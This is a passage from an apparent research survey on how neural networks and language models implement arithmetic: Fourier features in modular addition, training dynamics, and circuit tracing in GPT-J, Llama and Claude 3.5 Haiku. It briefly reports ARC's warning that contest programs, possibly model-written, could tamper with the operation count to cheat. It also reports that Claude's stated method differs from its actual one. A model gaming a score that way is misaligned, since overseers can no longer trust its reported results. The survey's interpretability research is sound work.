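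Sampling 10,000 random sequences would typically give the accuracy of the network with 432 weights to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

Such an explanation would be much more useful for estimating the probability of rare events than for measuring average accuracy, which alone gives little reason to look for one. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the behavior would take about 10¹⁸ random runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

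### Is the standard too strict?

The standard is too strict as a test of whether researchers have learned anything useful about a network. ARC's partial analysis of the 432-weight network was good enough to design a more accurate one. Yip and colleagues identified how the MLP doubles a frequency, although the error bound they could prove was roughly ten or more times the actual error. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses a shortcut, or what will happen if they remove part of it, may not need an estimate of the network's accuracy.

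The standard is more useful for finding what an explanation leaves out. Understanding five of 16 neurons well can look like good progress until someone tries to calculate the network's accuracy from those five. The standard also reveals the combined error from approximations that seem harmless individually.

But an explanation could pass without giving anyone a recovered algorithm. ARC expects explanations of real networks to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible, with another program reading them to produce the estimates. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but says it may not be "interpretability".

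ARC's later results mostly concern random problems rather than trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several such problems, including estimating how much of a space satisfies a list of random inequalities. Other methods beat sampling on wide networks with random weights but break down as the number of layers grows. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The announcement called estimation for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

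The contest is also an experiment in automation. ARC encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like, because a numerical score gives the models something definite to improve. ARC warns that a program could cheat by tampering with the operation count, and it doesn't know whether people will learn anything general from entries that models mostly wrote.

ARC hopes to explain trained networks by starting from random weights and adapting its methods to each step of training. According to *Returning to ARC*, written by the organisation's executive director in 2026, ARC's main bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

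## Deriving the learned algorithm from the training process, 2023 to 2026

For modular addition, researchers have already worked out part of how training turns random weights into a trained network, which ARC hopes to do more generally. They wanted to know why training finds Fourier features even though a network could fit every training pair without them.

Most of their theory concerns a simpler network than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded. It has a single layer of hidden neurons, with no attention and no trainable embedding. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the possible answers. The proofs use neurons that square their input, because squaring is easier to analyse than ReLU. For the inputs a and b, a neuron therefore adds

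(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the logit for each candidate answer c.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, looked for the explanation in the kind of solution that training tends to reach. For one pair of inputs, the margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. A network's margin is the smallest of these over all pairs. Larger weights give larger margins, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Wei and colleagues linked margins to training in 2019 by proving that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest total of loss and penalty approaches the largest margin possible for weights of that overall size.

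To see what this requires of a single neuron, expand the square into u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b². The first and last terms each depend on only one of the inputs, so on average over all pairs they don't favour the right answer. Only the product u_a v_b does. In terms of waves, the neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

Σ_k U_k V_k W_k cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w),

where U_k, V_k and W_k are the sizes of the wave of frequency k in the three lists, and φ_u, φ_v and φ_w are the phases of those waves. The cosine is largest when the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

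The product of three sizes explains why each neuron uses one frequency. If a neuron divided its weights equally between two frequencies, keeping the same sum of squares, each wave would shrink by a factor of √2, and each product would shrink by a factor of 2√2. The two products would add up to only 71% of the product from a single frequency.

The margin depends on the worst pair and the strongest wrong answer, so an argument about averages isn't enough for the whole network. Morwani and colleagues therefore construct a network of single-frequency neurons in which every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. Its worst case equals its average, so no network of the same size can do better. They also prove that every network with the largest margin consists of such neurons and uses every frequency at least once. In the earlier example with p = 7, all the wrong answers tied at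 −0.5 when all three frequencies were included.

The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons and an unusual penalty that sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas weight decay sums their squares. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with this penalty to add modulo 71, the margin approached the predicted maximum and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. In networks with ReLU and ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron still had about 90% of its power at its strongest frequency.

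The transformers use only a handful of frequencies, whereas the theorem predicts that every frequency appears. But the theorem covers only networks without a trainable embedding, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that one-layer networks of this kind do learn every frequency.

The same method works for sparse parity and for combining members of a group. In sparse parity, the network multiplies k chosen inputs out of n, each equal to 1 or −1, and the largest margin requires weights of equal size on those k inputs and zero weight on the rest. In the group task, each neuron must use a single irreducible representation. The group theorem needs a condition that holds for permutations of up to five objects. Trained networks matched the predictions on both tasks, so margin maximisation may be a more general principle. But it describes only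 the network with the largest margin, and does not explain how training reaches that network or which neuron learns which frequency.

### The same features in kernel machines

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. They used kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the similarities with suitable weights. Solving a set of linear equations gives weights that fit the training data exactly. The measure of similarity is normally fixed in advance, so a kernel machine learns no features of its own. A method called the recursive feature machine changes the measure in rounds:

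1. Fit a kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product,
   G = (1/n) Σ_i J_i J_iᵀ,
   where the table J_i records how each output responds to small changes in each part of training input i. G shows which directions in the input affect the outputs most.
3. Use the square root of G to give those directions more weight in the similarity measure, and start again.

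For arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test loss barely changed for the first eight rounds and test accuracy stayed near zero, then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, G was changing steadily. The part of G that links the two input numbers was becoming circulant, meaning each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place. Its distance from a perfect circulant pattern fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds.

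Circulant tables are closely related to Fourier features because multiplying a wave by such a table changes its size and phase but not its frequency. The table therefore handles each frequency separately. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features, trained on all pairs, carries out the trigonometric algorithm using every frequency. However, they chose the features themselves for this proof and used a separate table for each answer, whereas the recursive method learns one table for all answers. They did not prove that the method's rounds must lead to circulant features.

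Their experiments do show that the circulant pattern is enough for a model to generalise. An ordinary kernel machine generalised after they transformed its inputs with a random circulant table, and it did better than the machines that had to learn the pattern. With the same transformation, neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000. Networks trained normally on half the pairs also developed circulant features, and a table computed from their first-layer weights had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the square root of G.

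Neural networks are therefore not the only models that tend to find these features. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't rely on weight size, circuit efficiency or a move from lazy to rich training, because none of these applies to their kernel machines. This is right for grokking in general, but those mechanisms may still operate in neural networks. One experiment suggests a connection, because a penalty on the size of G, like weight decay, induced grokking in a network that had failed to grok without regularisation.

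Other learners might also strengthen the input directions to which their current predictions are most sensitive. In support, Mallinar and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar correlations between weights and G in networks of various depths and designs, and work in which the recursive method filled in missing entries of simple tables.

### How the neurons combine

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Yale University gave the fullest account of the simple network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23, using the same input weights for both numbers, x and y. After training, each neuron's input weights followed a wave cos(wj + φ) and its output weights followed cos(wj + 2φ), where j runs over the 23 numbers. The margin argument requires this doubled phase because both input phases are φ.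 Yip and colleagues had seen the same doubling in their networks.

The calculation is easiest to follow with squaring in place of ReLU. The neuron first adds its two input weights:

cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) = 2 cos(w(x − y)/2) cos(w(x + y)/2 + φ).

Squaring this gives

2 cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [ 1 + cos(w(x + y) + 2φ) ].

Multiplying by the output weight for a candidate j gives the neuron's contribution to that logit:

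cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [ cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2 cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ) ].

The first term in the brackets is largest when j is the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. If the neurons at one frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, the noise adds up to zero. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° would be enough.

The factor in front remains. It depends on the distance between x and y, like the extra factor in the Pizza algorithm. Multiplying it by the first term gives

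½ cos(w(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(w(2y − j)).

When the network adds up all the frequencies, each of these waves produces a peak where its angle is zero and a small constant everywhere else. The logits therefore have a peak at x + y and two false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For x = 3 and y = 9 with p = 23, one set of neurons covering all 11 frequencies gives the right answer, 12, a score of 5.25. It gives the false peaks at 6 and 18 a score of 2.375 and every other number −0.5. Larger weights multiply all these scores, so the right answer's probability can come as close to 1 as training requires. If x and y are equal, the three peaks coincide, so the network should give the right answer an especially high probability.

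ReLU works in a similar way because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, and the |z|/2 term, like the square, is the same for z and −z. He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² or z⁴, but fell to about 4%, the chance level for 23 possible answers, with z or z³, which change sign when z does.

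They also built networks by hand from 128 neurons of fixed size to test whether the spread of frequencies and phases matters. When the phases were spread around the whole circle, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When they used all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

### Competition between frequencies

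Before training, every neuron's random weights contain waves of all frequencies. To explain why one survives, He and colleagues analysed training from very small weights. The network then gives all answers nearly equal probability, and each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of the rest. Let α be the size of a frequency's wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Their rates of change are approximately

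α′ = 2pαβ cos D,
β′ = pα² cos D,
D′ = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

If D is within a quarter turn of zero, cos D is positive and both waves grow. Under the proof's starting conditions, the third equation moves D towards zero, which speeds up growth, and D moves faster when the waves are larger. Growth also speeds up with size, so a small lead becomes a large one. If D is zero for two frequencies and one starts 20% larger, it grows tenfold in the time the other takes to grow about fourfold.

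In simulations, the winning frequency usually started with a relatively large wave and a small D. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide the outcome. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start at equal size, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. Their proof doesn't cover the effect of starting size, but the growth equations and the simulations support it.

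The same analysis explains the even spread of phases. Training aligns each neuron's input and output phases with each other but doesn't favour any particular phase, so phases that start out random end up spread over the whole circle. The noise then cancels without the neurons having to interact.

This account also shows how training could reach the solution that Morwani and colleagues described. While the logits are small, reducing the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin, so training pushes each neuron towards a single frequency from the start, without first having to find the best network overall.

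The competition may also explain Nanda's remark that some directions in the transformer's embedding were already aligned with their eventual waves before training. But the equations describe only the early stage of training in a simpler network. In a transformer, all the neurons share one embedding, so their frequencies can affect one another. 575-lab saw one frequency grow and then almost disappear, which would be unexpected if the frequencies grew independently.

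### Grokking in three stages

Training on every pair leaves nothing to generalise to, so He and colleagues studied grokking in a separate experiment. They trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay and identified three stages:

- In the first stage, the network memorises the training pairs. Frequencies compete as before, but the missing pairs disturb the process, so each neuron has one leading frequency with noise at the others.
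- In the second, the leading frequencies keep growing while weight decay removes the others. The test loss drops sharply, although the total size of the weights is still increasing.
- From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

The network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 9 and 9 + 3. While it did so, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it memorised those later. Test accuracy reached about 70% by the end of memorisation, but only because the network treats its two inputs identically. It answered 9 + 3 correctly if it had memorised 3 + 9, and failed on pairs it had seen in neither order.

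This account agrees with Nanda and colleagues that useful structure forms before the network generalises well, and with Swaroop's finding that memorising networks already contain much of what the algorithm needs. It differs on the role of weight size, because here the main improvement came while the weights were growing. The three stages describe measurements. The proofs about competition assume training on every pair, so they don't show that weight decay must turn a memorising network into one that generalises.

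### The strongest frequency first

He and colleagues explain which frequency wins within a neuron. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, had earlier explained the order in which a whole network learns its frequencies. When two-layer networks start from very small weights, their loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Kunin and colleagues approximate this with a procedure that repeats two phases:

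1. Most neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each one turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the error that remains. Kunin and colleagues call the strength of this match its utility. The neuron's direction changes much faster than its size, so the loss stays flat.
2. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together until they can reduce it no further, which leaves a new error for the dormant neurons.

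To apply this to modular addition, they represent each number by a shifted copy of one template, a list of p numbers. The template can contain some frequencies more strongly than others. A dormant neuron's utility is a sum over frequencies of products of three wave sizes, as in Morwani and colleagues' formula, but each product also depends on the strength of that frequency in the template. The neuron therefore turns towards the strongest frequency. Once the active neurons have learned that frequency, it disappears from the error, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the next strongest.

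In an experiment with p = 20, the template contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order, and the procedure closely matched the steps in its loss. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time that depends on the inverse cube of a frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes this minimum eight times as long, all else being equal.

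Most modular addition experiments represent a number by a spike, which contains every frequency equally, so this theory doesn't predict which frequency a network will learn first. The random starting weights must determine that, as in the competition that He and colleagues describe.

Results from other simple models support the idea that networks learn the strongest remaining component first. Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient descent with very small steps in one kind of linear network, as the starting weights shrink towards zero. It also reproduces earlier results for a second kind of linear network and for simplified transformers that learn to fit linear relationships to examples in their input. For modular addition, they simplified further by letting a group of neurons become active together. They acknowledge that the framework covers only two-layer networks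 and that real loss curves don't always fall in visible steps.

### From addition to any finite group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended the Yale group's analysis to networks that combine any two members of a finite group. Because representations can consist of matrices, each neuron has a matrix of Fourier coefficients for every representation instead of a single wave size and phase.

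They separate training into two stages. In the first, each neuron's three lists of weights keep a fixed length and can only change direction, while a small constant holds down the network's output. They show that this approximately increases a quantity

Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr( Ŵ_ρ* V̂_ρ Û_ρ ),

where ρ runs over the irreducible representations except the trivial one (which assigns 1 to every member), d_ρ is the size of its matrices, and Û_ρ, V̂_ρ and Ŵ_ρ are the coefficients of the first input, second input and output weights. The star means flipping a matrix across its diagonal and taking complex conjugates. This is the matrix version of the product of three wave sizes.

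The proof classifies all the points at which this process could stop. With probability 1, every neuron ends up at a point where it uses one representation, together with its complex conjugate. The other points either can be reached only from starting weights that have zero probability or are saddles, where almost any small disturbance makes the process move away.

The coefficients also become as simple as possible. Each surviving matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found in trained ReLU networks has the same form, since each neuron reads a representation's matrix through a pair of arrows. This agreement is useful evidence because they studied finished networks with a different non-linear function.

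In the second stage, the directions stay fixed and only the overall scale grows. The loss then falls towards zero if the right answer already has the highest score for every pair. He and colleagues proved that this condition holds for wide networks on groups in which the order of the elements being combined doesn't matter, including modular addition. For other groups, they have only experiments. They tested a group of 21 members whose representations include 3 × 3 matrices, and the trained neurons had the predicted pattern.

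The random initial weights also affect which representations neurons learn here. In experiments on rearrangements of four objects, neurons learned representations with larger matrices more often. Representations with smaller matrices can reach higher values of Ω, so a theory based only on the best final value would have predicted the opposite. The likely reason for the result is that a larger matrix has more entries, which gives it an initial advantage when the weights are random.

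### What the proofs assume

The main theoretical results rest on similar simplifications:

| Result | Non-linear function | Loss | Starting weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues, largest margin | Square | Cross-entropy with a vanishing, non-standard penalty | Not considered | All pairs |
| Mallinar and colleagues, circulant features | Quadratic kernel | Squared error, fitted exactly | None; features chosen for the proof | All pairs |
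| Kunin and colleagues, order of frequencies | Square | Squared error | Vanishingly small | All pairs |
| He and colleagues, competition | Square | Cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | Very small, with all frequencies in a neuron equal | All pairs |
| He and colleagues, finite groups | Square | Cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | Random directions of fixed length, small output | All pairs |

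Squaring is probably the least serious of these assumptions. The networks in the February experiments used ReLU and still developed the predicted phases and frequencies. ReLU adds weaker waves at multiples of the main frequency, and the theory predicts that the push towards each multiple falls with the square of that multiple. In practice, networks train more reliably with ReLU, because with squaring a few well-aligned neurons can grow so fast that they dominate the output.

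The approximation for small logits is more worrying. The group proof shows what happens after unlimited training under the approximate loss, but it guarantees only for a limited time that the real network stays close to the approximate one. The experiments suggest that the pattern survives, and the neurons may already have settled on their representations by the time the approximation fails.

The largest gap comes from assuming complete data, because a proof that starts from the full table cannot explain how networks fill in answers they have never seen. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines and the models in the three-stage grokking experiment both learned from part of the table, but that evidence is experimental.

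When a feature depends on several sets of weights multiplied together, each set grows faster when the others are large, so training favours features that already have a lead and concentrates on a few of them. Of the principles in these papers, this is the most likely to hold more widely. The same kind of multiplication appears in Muşat and colleagues' analysis of induction heads, and in the linear networks and simplified transformers that Kunin and colleagues studied. In modular addition, though, the frequencies can compete separately because the task treats all numbers alike and the waves don't interfere with one another. Features of ordinary text aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions.

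## The search for the same algorithms in language models, 2023 to 2026

Arithmetic offers the most direct test of whether these results carry over to large language models, because these models learn to add from ordinary text and researchers can compare the mechanisms they find with the Clock and the Pizza. In 2023 Stolfo and colleagues located the parts of several language models involved in arithmetic, but did not work out how those parts produce an answer. Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition in that its sums don't wrap round. A network that represented numbers only by their position on a circle of 100 could not distinguish 119 from 19, so it also needs some measure of size.

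### Waves in a fine-tuned model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a language model computes the approximate size of a sum and its remainders separately. They took GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, and trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. To see how each attention or MLP block affected the answer, they passed that block's output alone through the unembedding. Some blocks raised the logits of all numbers near the right answer, 108. Others raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10.

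In Fourier terms, slow waves give the rough size and fast waves, which repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers, give the last digit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out either the waves with periods longer than about 10 or the faster ones. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

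The model's mistakes fitted the explanation. Without slow waves from the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still ended in the right digit. Without fast waves from attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

The fast waves came from pretraining, the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it pretrained number embeddings and trained the rest. Small networks do learn Fourier features when trained on modular addition. Ordinary addition may encourage this less because nothing in the task wraps round, whereas the last digits of written numbers repeat every ten.

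Other models made mistakes of the expected kind. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of its errors, and GPT-4 was in all of its errors. This is weaker evidence, because a carrying mistake in schoolbook addition also makes the answer wrong by a multiple of 10.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied models without training them further on arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They proposed that each model represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

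cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, this representation is a helix, on which a number's height gives its size and its angle gives its remainder when divided by the period. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, a model would add a turn of 6 steps to a turn of 9 and end at 5. On the circle with period 100, it would end at 95.

They tested the helix by patching: they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activations at that number with the fitted helix for the original one, and measured how much the logit for the original answer rose. At the best layer, the real activations raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect, so the fitting procedure alone didn't produce the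 result.

In GPT-J they describe the calculation as follows:

1. The model places each number on its own helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. Later MLPs, in layers 19 to 27, read the answer from this helix.

Twenty heads together had 84% of the effect of all 448. When 1% of the MLP neurons were left active and the rest were held at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved about three quarters of that performance.

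Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models use the Clock, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the third step. Either the Clock, which multiplies waves, or the Pizza, which adds them and doubles the angle, could produce a helix for a + b. The evidence for that helix was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix also isn't the whole representation of a number. For division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method preserved more of the effect than the helix did.

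### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had come to a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama 3. They looked at single neurons. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit for the four basic operations that preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's logit came to the highest one. About 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough.

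Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Many neurons each slightly raise the logit of the right answer, and no single neuron determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they contrast with a robust algorithm and a memorised table.

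A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, but the criterion was loose because the prompts that activated a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with those that fitted the heuristic. The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts that type should help with, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons whose heuristics applied to a particular prompt did far more harm than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons.

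They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and saw nothing like grokking. The final set of heuristics built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. But the model could already do arithmetic well at step 23,000, so a sudden change could have happened earlier.

### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

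In March 2025 Anthropic traced a single sum through one of its commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by training a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than neurons, and about 235 are active at each token. An attribution graph then shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer.

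For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. On one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 if the rough sum is less than 5 away from the true sum.

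The feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. This intermediate step helps because no neuron can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A neuron adds a contribution from each number before applying its non-linear function. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same contributions. A later neuron can detect the sum by combining several table entries.

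Interventions on the model mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the rough size of the answer but changed the last digit as if the model had added 9 and 9. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, checked that the model had used the same features as before to produce its answer in that conversation. They suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process that it cannot draw on when it explains.

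They also found the table entry for 6 and 9 active in text with no written sum. One case was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could predict the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model uses the heuristic in different contexts, even though it handles only particular digits.

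### What the graph leaves out

Because the graph treats attention as given, it shows what information reached the equals sign but not why the model's attention heads moved it there. The substitute also reproduces the MLPs with an average normalised error of 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the graph records as error nodes that nobody can interpret. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the best substitute gave the same next token only half the time on a set of test prompts.

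Ameisen and colleagues then prune each graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth. To simplify the published diagrams further, people group the features by hand and omit those that seem uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". These numbers are averages or come from other prompts, so they don't give the share missing for 36 + 59. But Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

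### Can both descriptions be right?

To a large extent they can, because a neuron can build a heuristic out of waves. Take a number whose last digit differs from 6 by d, and add up three of the waves on the helix:

cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/2).

The total is 3 if the number ends in 6 and at most 0.5 otherwise. Suppose a neuron adds this to the matching total for a second number ending in 9. The sum is 6 when both digits match and at most 3.5 otherwise, so with a threshold of 4 the neuron acts exactly as the table entry for 6 and 9. A researcher would see a narrow rule or a few points on circles, depending on whether they looked at the neuron or its input.

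Ameisen and colleagues report that their features largely match the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and that some respond much like the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. Other features, such as those for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, have no simple description in terms of the periods of those waves.

The small modular addition networks would also look like bags of heuristics to someone who studied one neuron at a time. Each neuron adds support to some answers, and the network gets the right answer because that answer has the most total support. It was reasonable to speak of an algorithm because one short formula, with a frequency and a few phases, predicted what nearly every neuron did. Nobody has found a formula that predicts the behaviour of a language model's neurons as well.

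The remaining disagreement is about how the model gets from a and b to a + b. It could use table entries for pairs of last digits, which would not require multiplying any waves, and the trace of 36 + 59 supports this explanation more directly than the Clock. The studies also disagree about which parts of the model do the addition. In Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model, attention supplied much of the information about last digits, whereas in GPT-J the attention heads mainly moved the numbers and the MLPs did most of the adding.

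### Counting characters to the end of a line

Old emails and scanned documents often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break, even though its input is tokens and doesn't show the layout. In the mid-2010s, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers found individual neurons in recurrent networks that tracked line length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks.

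In one example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin", with its space, would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line before "aluminum". It needs to count the characters so far, compare the count with the width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream, which capture 95% of the variation among the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Ten features, each active over a range of counts, mark out the curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise, since a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for every count would use too many dimensions. Many attention heads build the curve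 together, because no single head can produce enough variation.

The comparison with the line's width uses rotation, and it is easiest to see on a plain circle. Put the count i at the angle wi and the width j at the angle wj. If an attention head rotates the first point by wd and then multiplies the two points together, as attention does with a query and a key, the result is

cos(w(j − i − d)),

which is largest when exactly d characters remain. Several heads with different values of d give a precise estimate. The Clock scores its candidate answers with the same kind of formula, and here the multiplication comes from the attention scores themselves. Finally, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

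Removing the six dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in those dimensions alone with the averages for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions. They admit that they made little progress at first, working without an attribution graph, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

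A later paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), raises doubt about how much a tidy curve matters. It reports training small add-on sets of weights for a model that breaks lines. One set pushed the activations towards an ideal helix, which raised the helix's fit from R² = 0.69 to 0.93, and had an average error of 7.3 characters. Another set, trained directly on the task, hardly changed the fit (0.73) but had an error of only 4.6 characters. For counts up to 300, beyond the original range of 150, the helix fitted all the versions poorly.

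### A network that learned to multiply

Recovering a mechanism can also help repair a network that fails to learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the intermediate steps. With ordinary training, a two-layer network with four heads per layer got under 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The small network reached 100% when the researchers first included the intermediate steps in the training examples, then removed a few of them after each pass through the data.

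To see what the network must keep track of, number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the answer depends on the running sum

ĉ_k = Σ_(i+j=k) a_i b_j + r_(k−1),

where r_(k−1) is the carry from the previous column. The digit is the remainder of ĉ_k after division by 10, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. A middle digit of a longer product depends on many pairs of digits scattered through the input.

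In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at an early position. When the network produces a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues could read the running sum fairly accurately from the second layer's activations in this network, but not in the one that had failed.

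The digits lie at the corners of a prism with two pentagonal faces, one for the even digits and one for the odd. Waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 produce this shape, and together with a constant they explain 84% of the variance in a typical dimension of the embedding and 99% in the final layer. The 84% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the fit has six adjustable terms for only ten digits and would explain over half the variance in random numbers.

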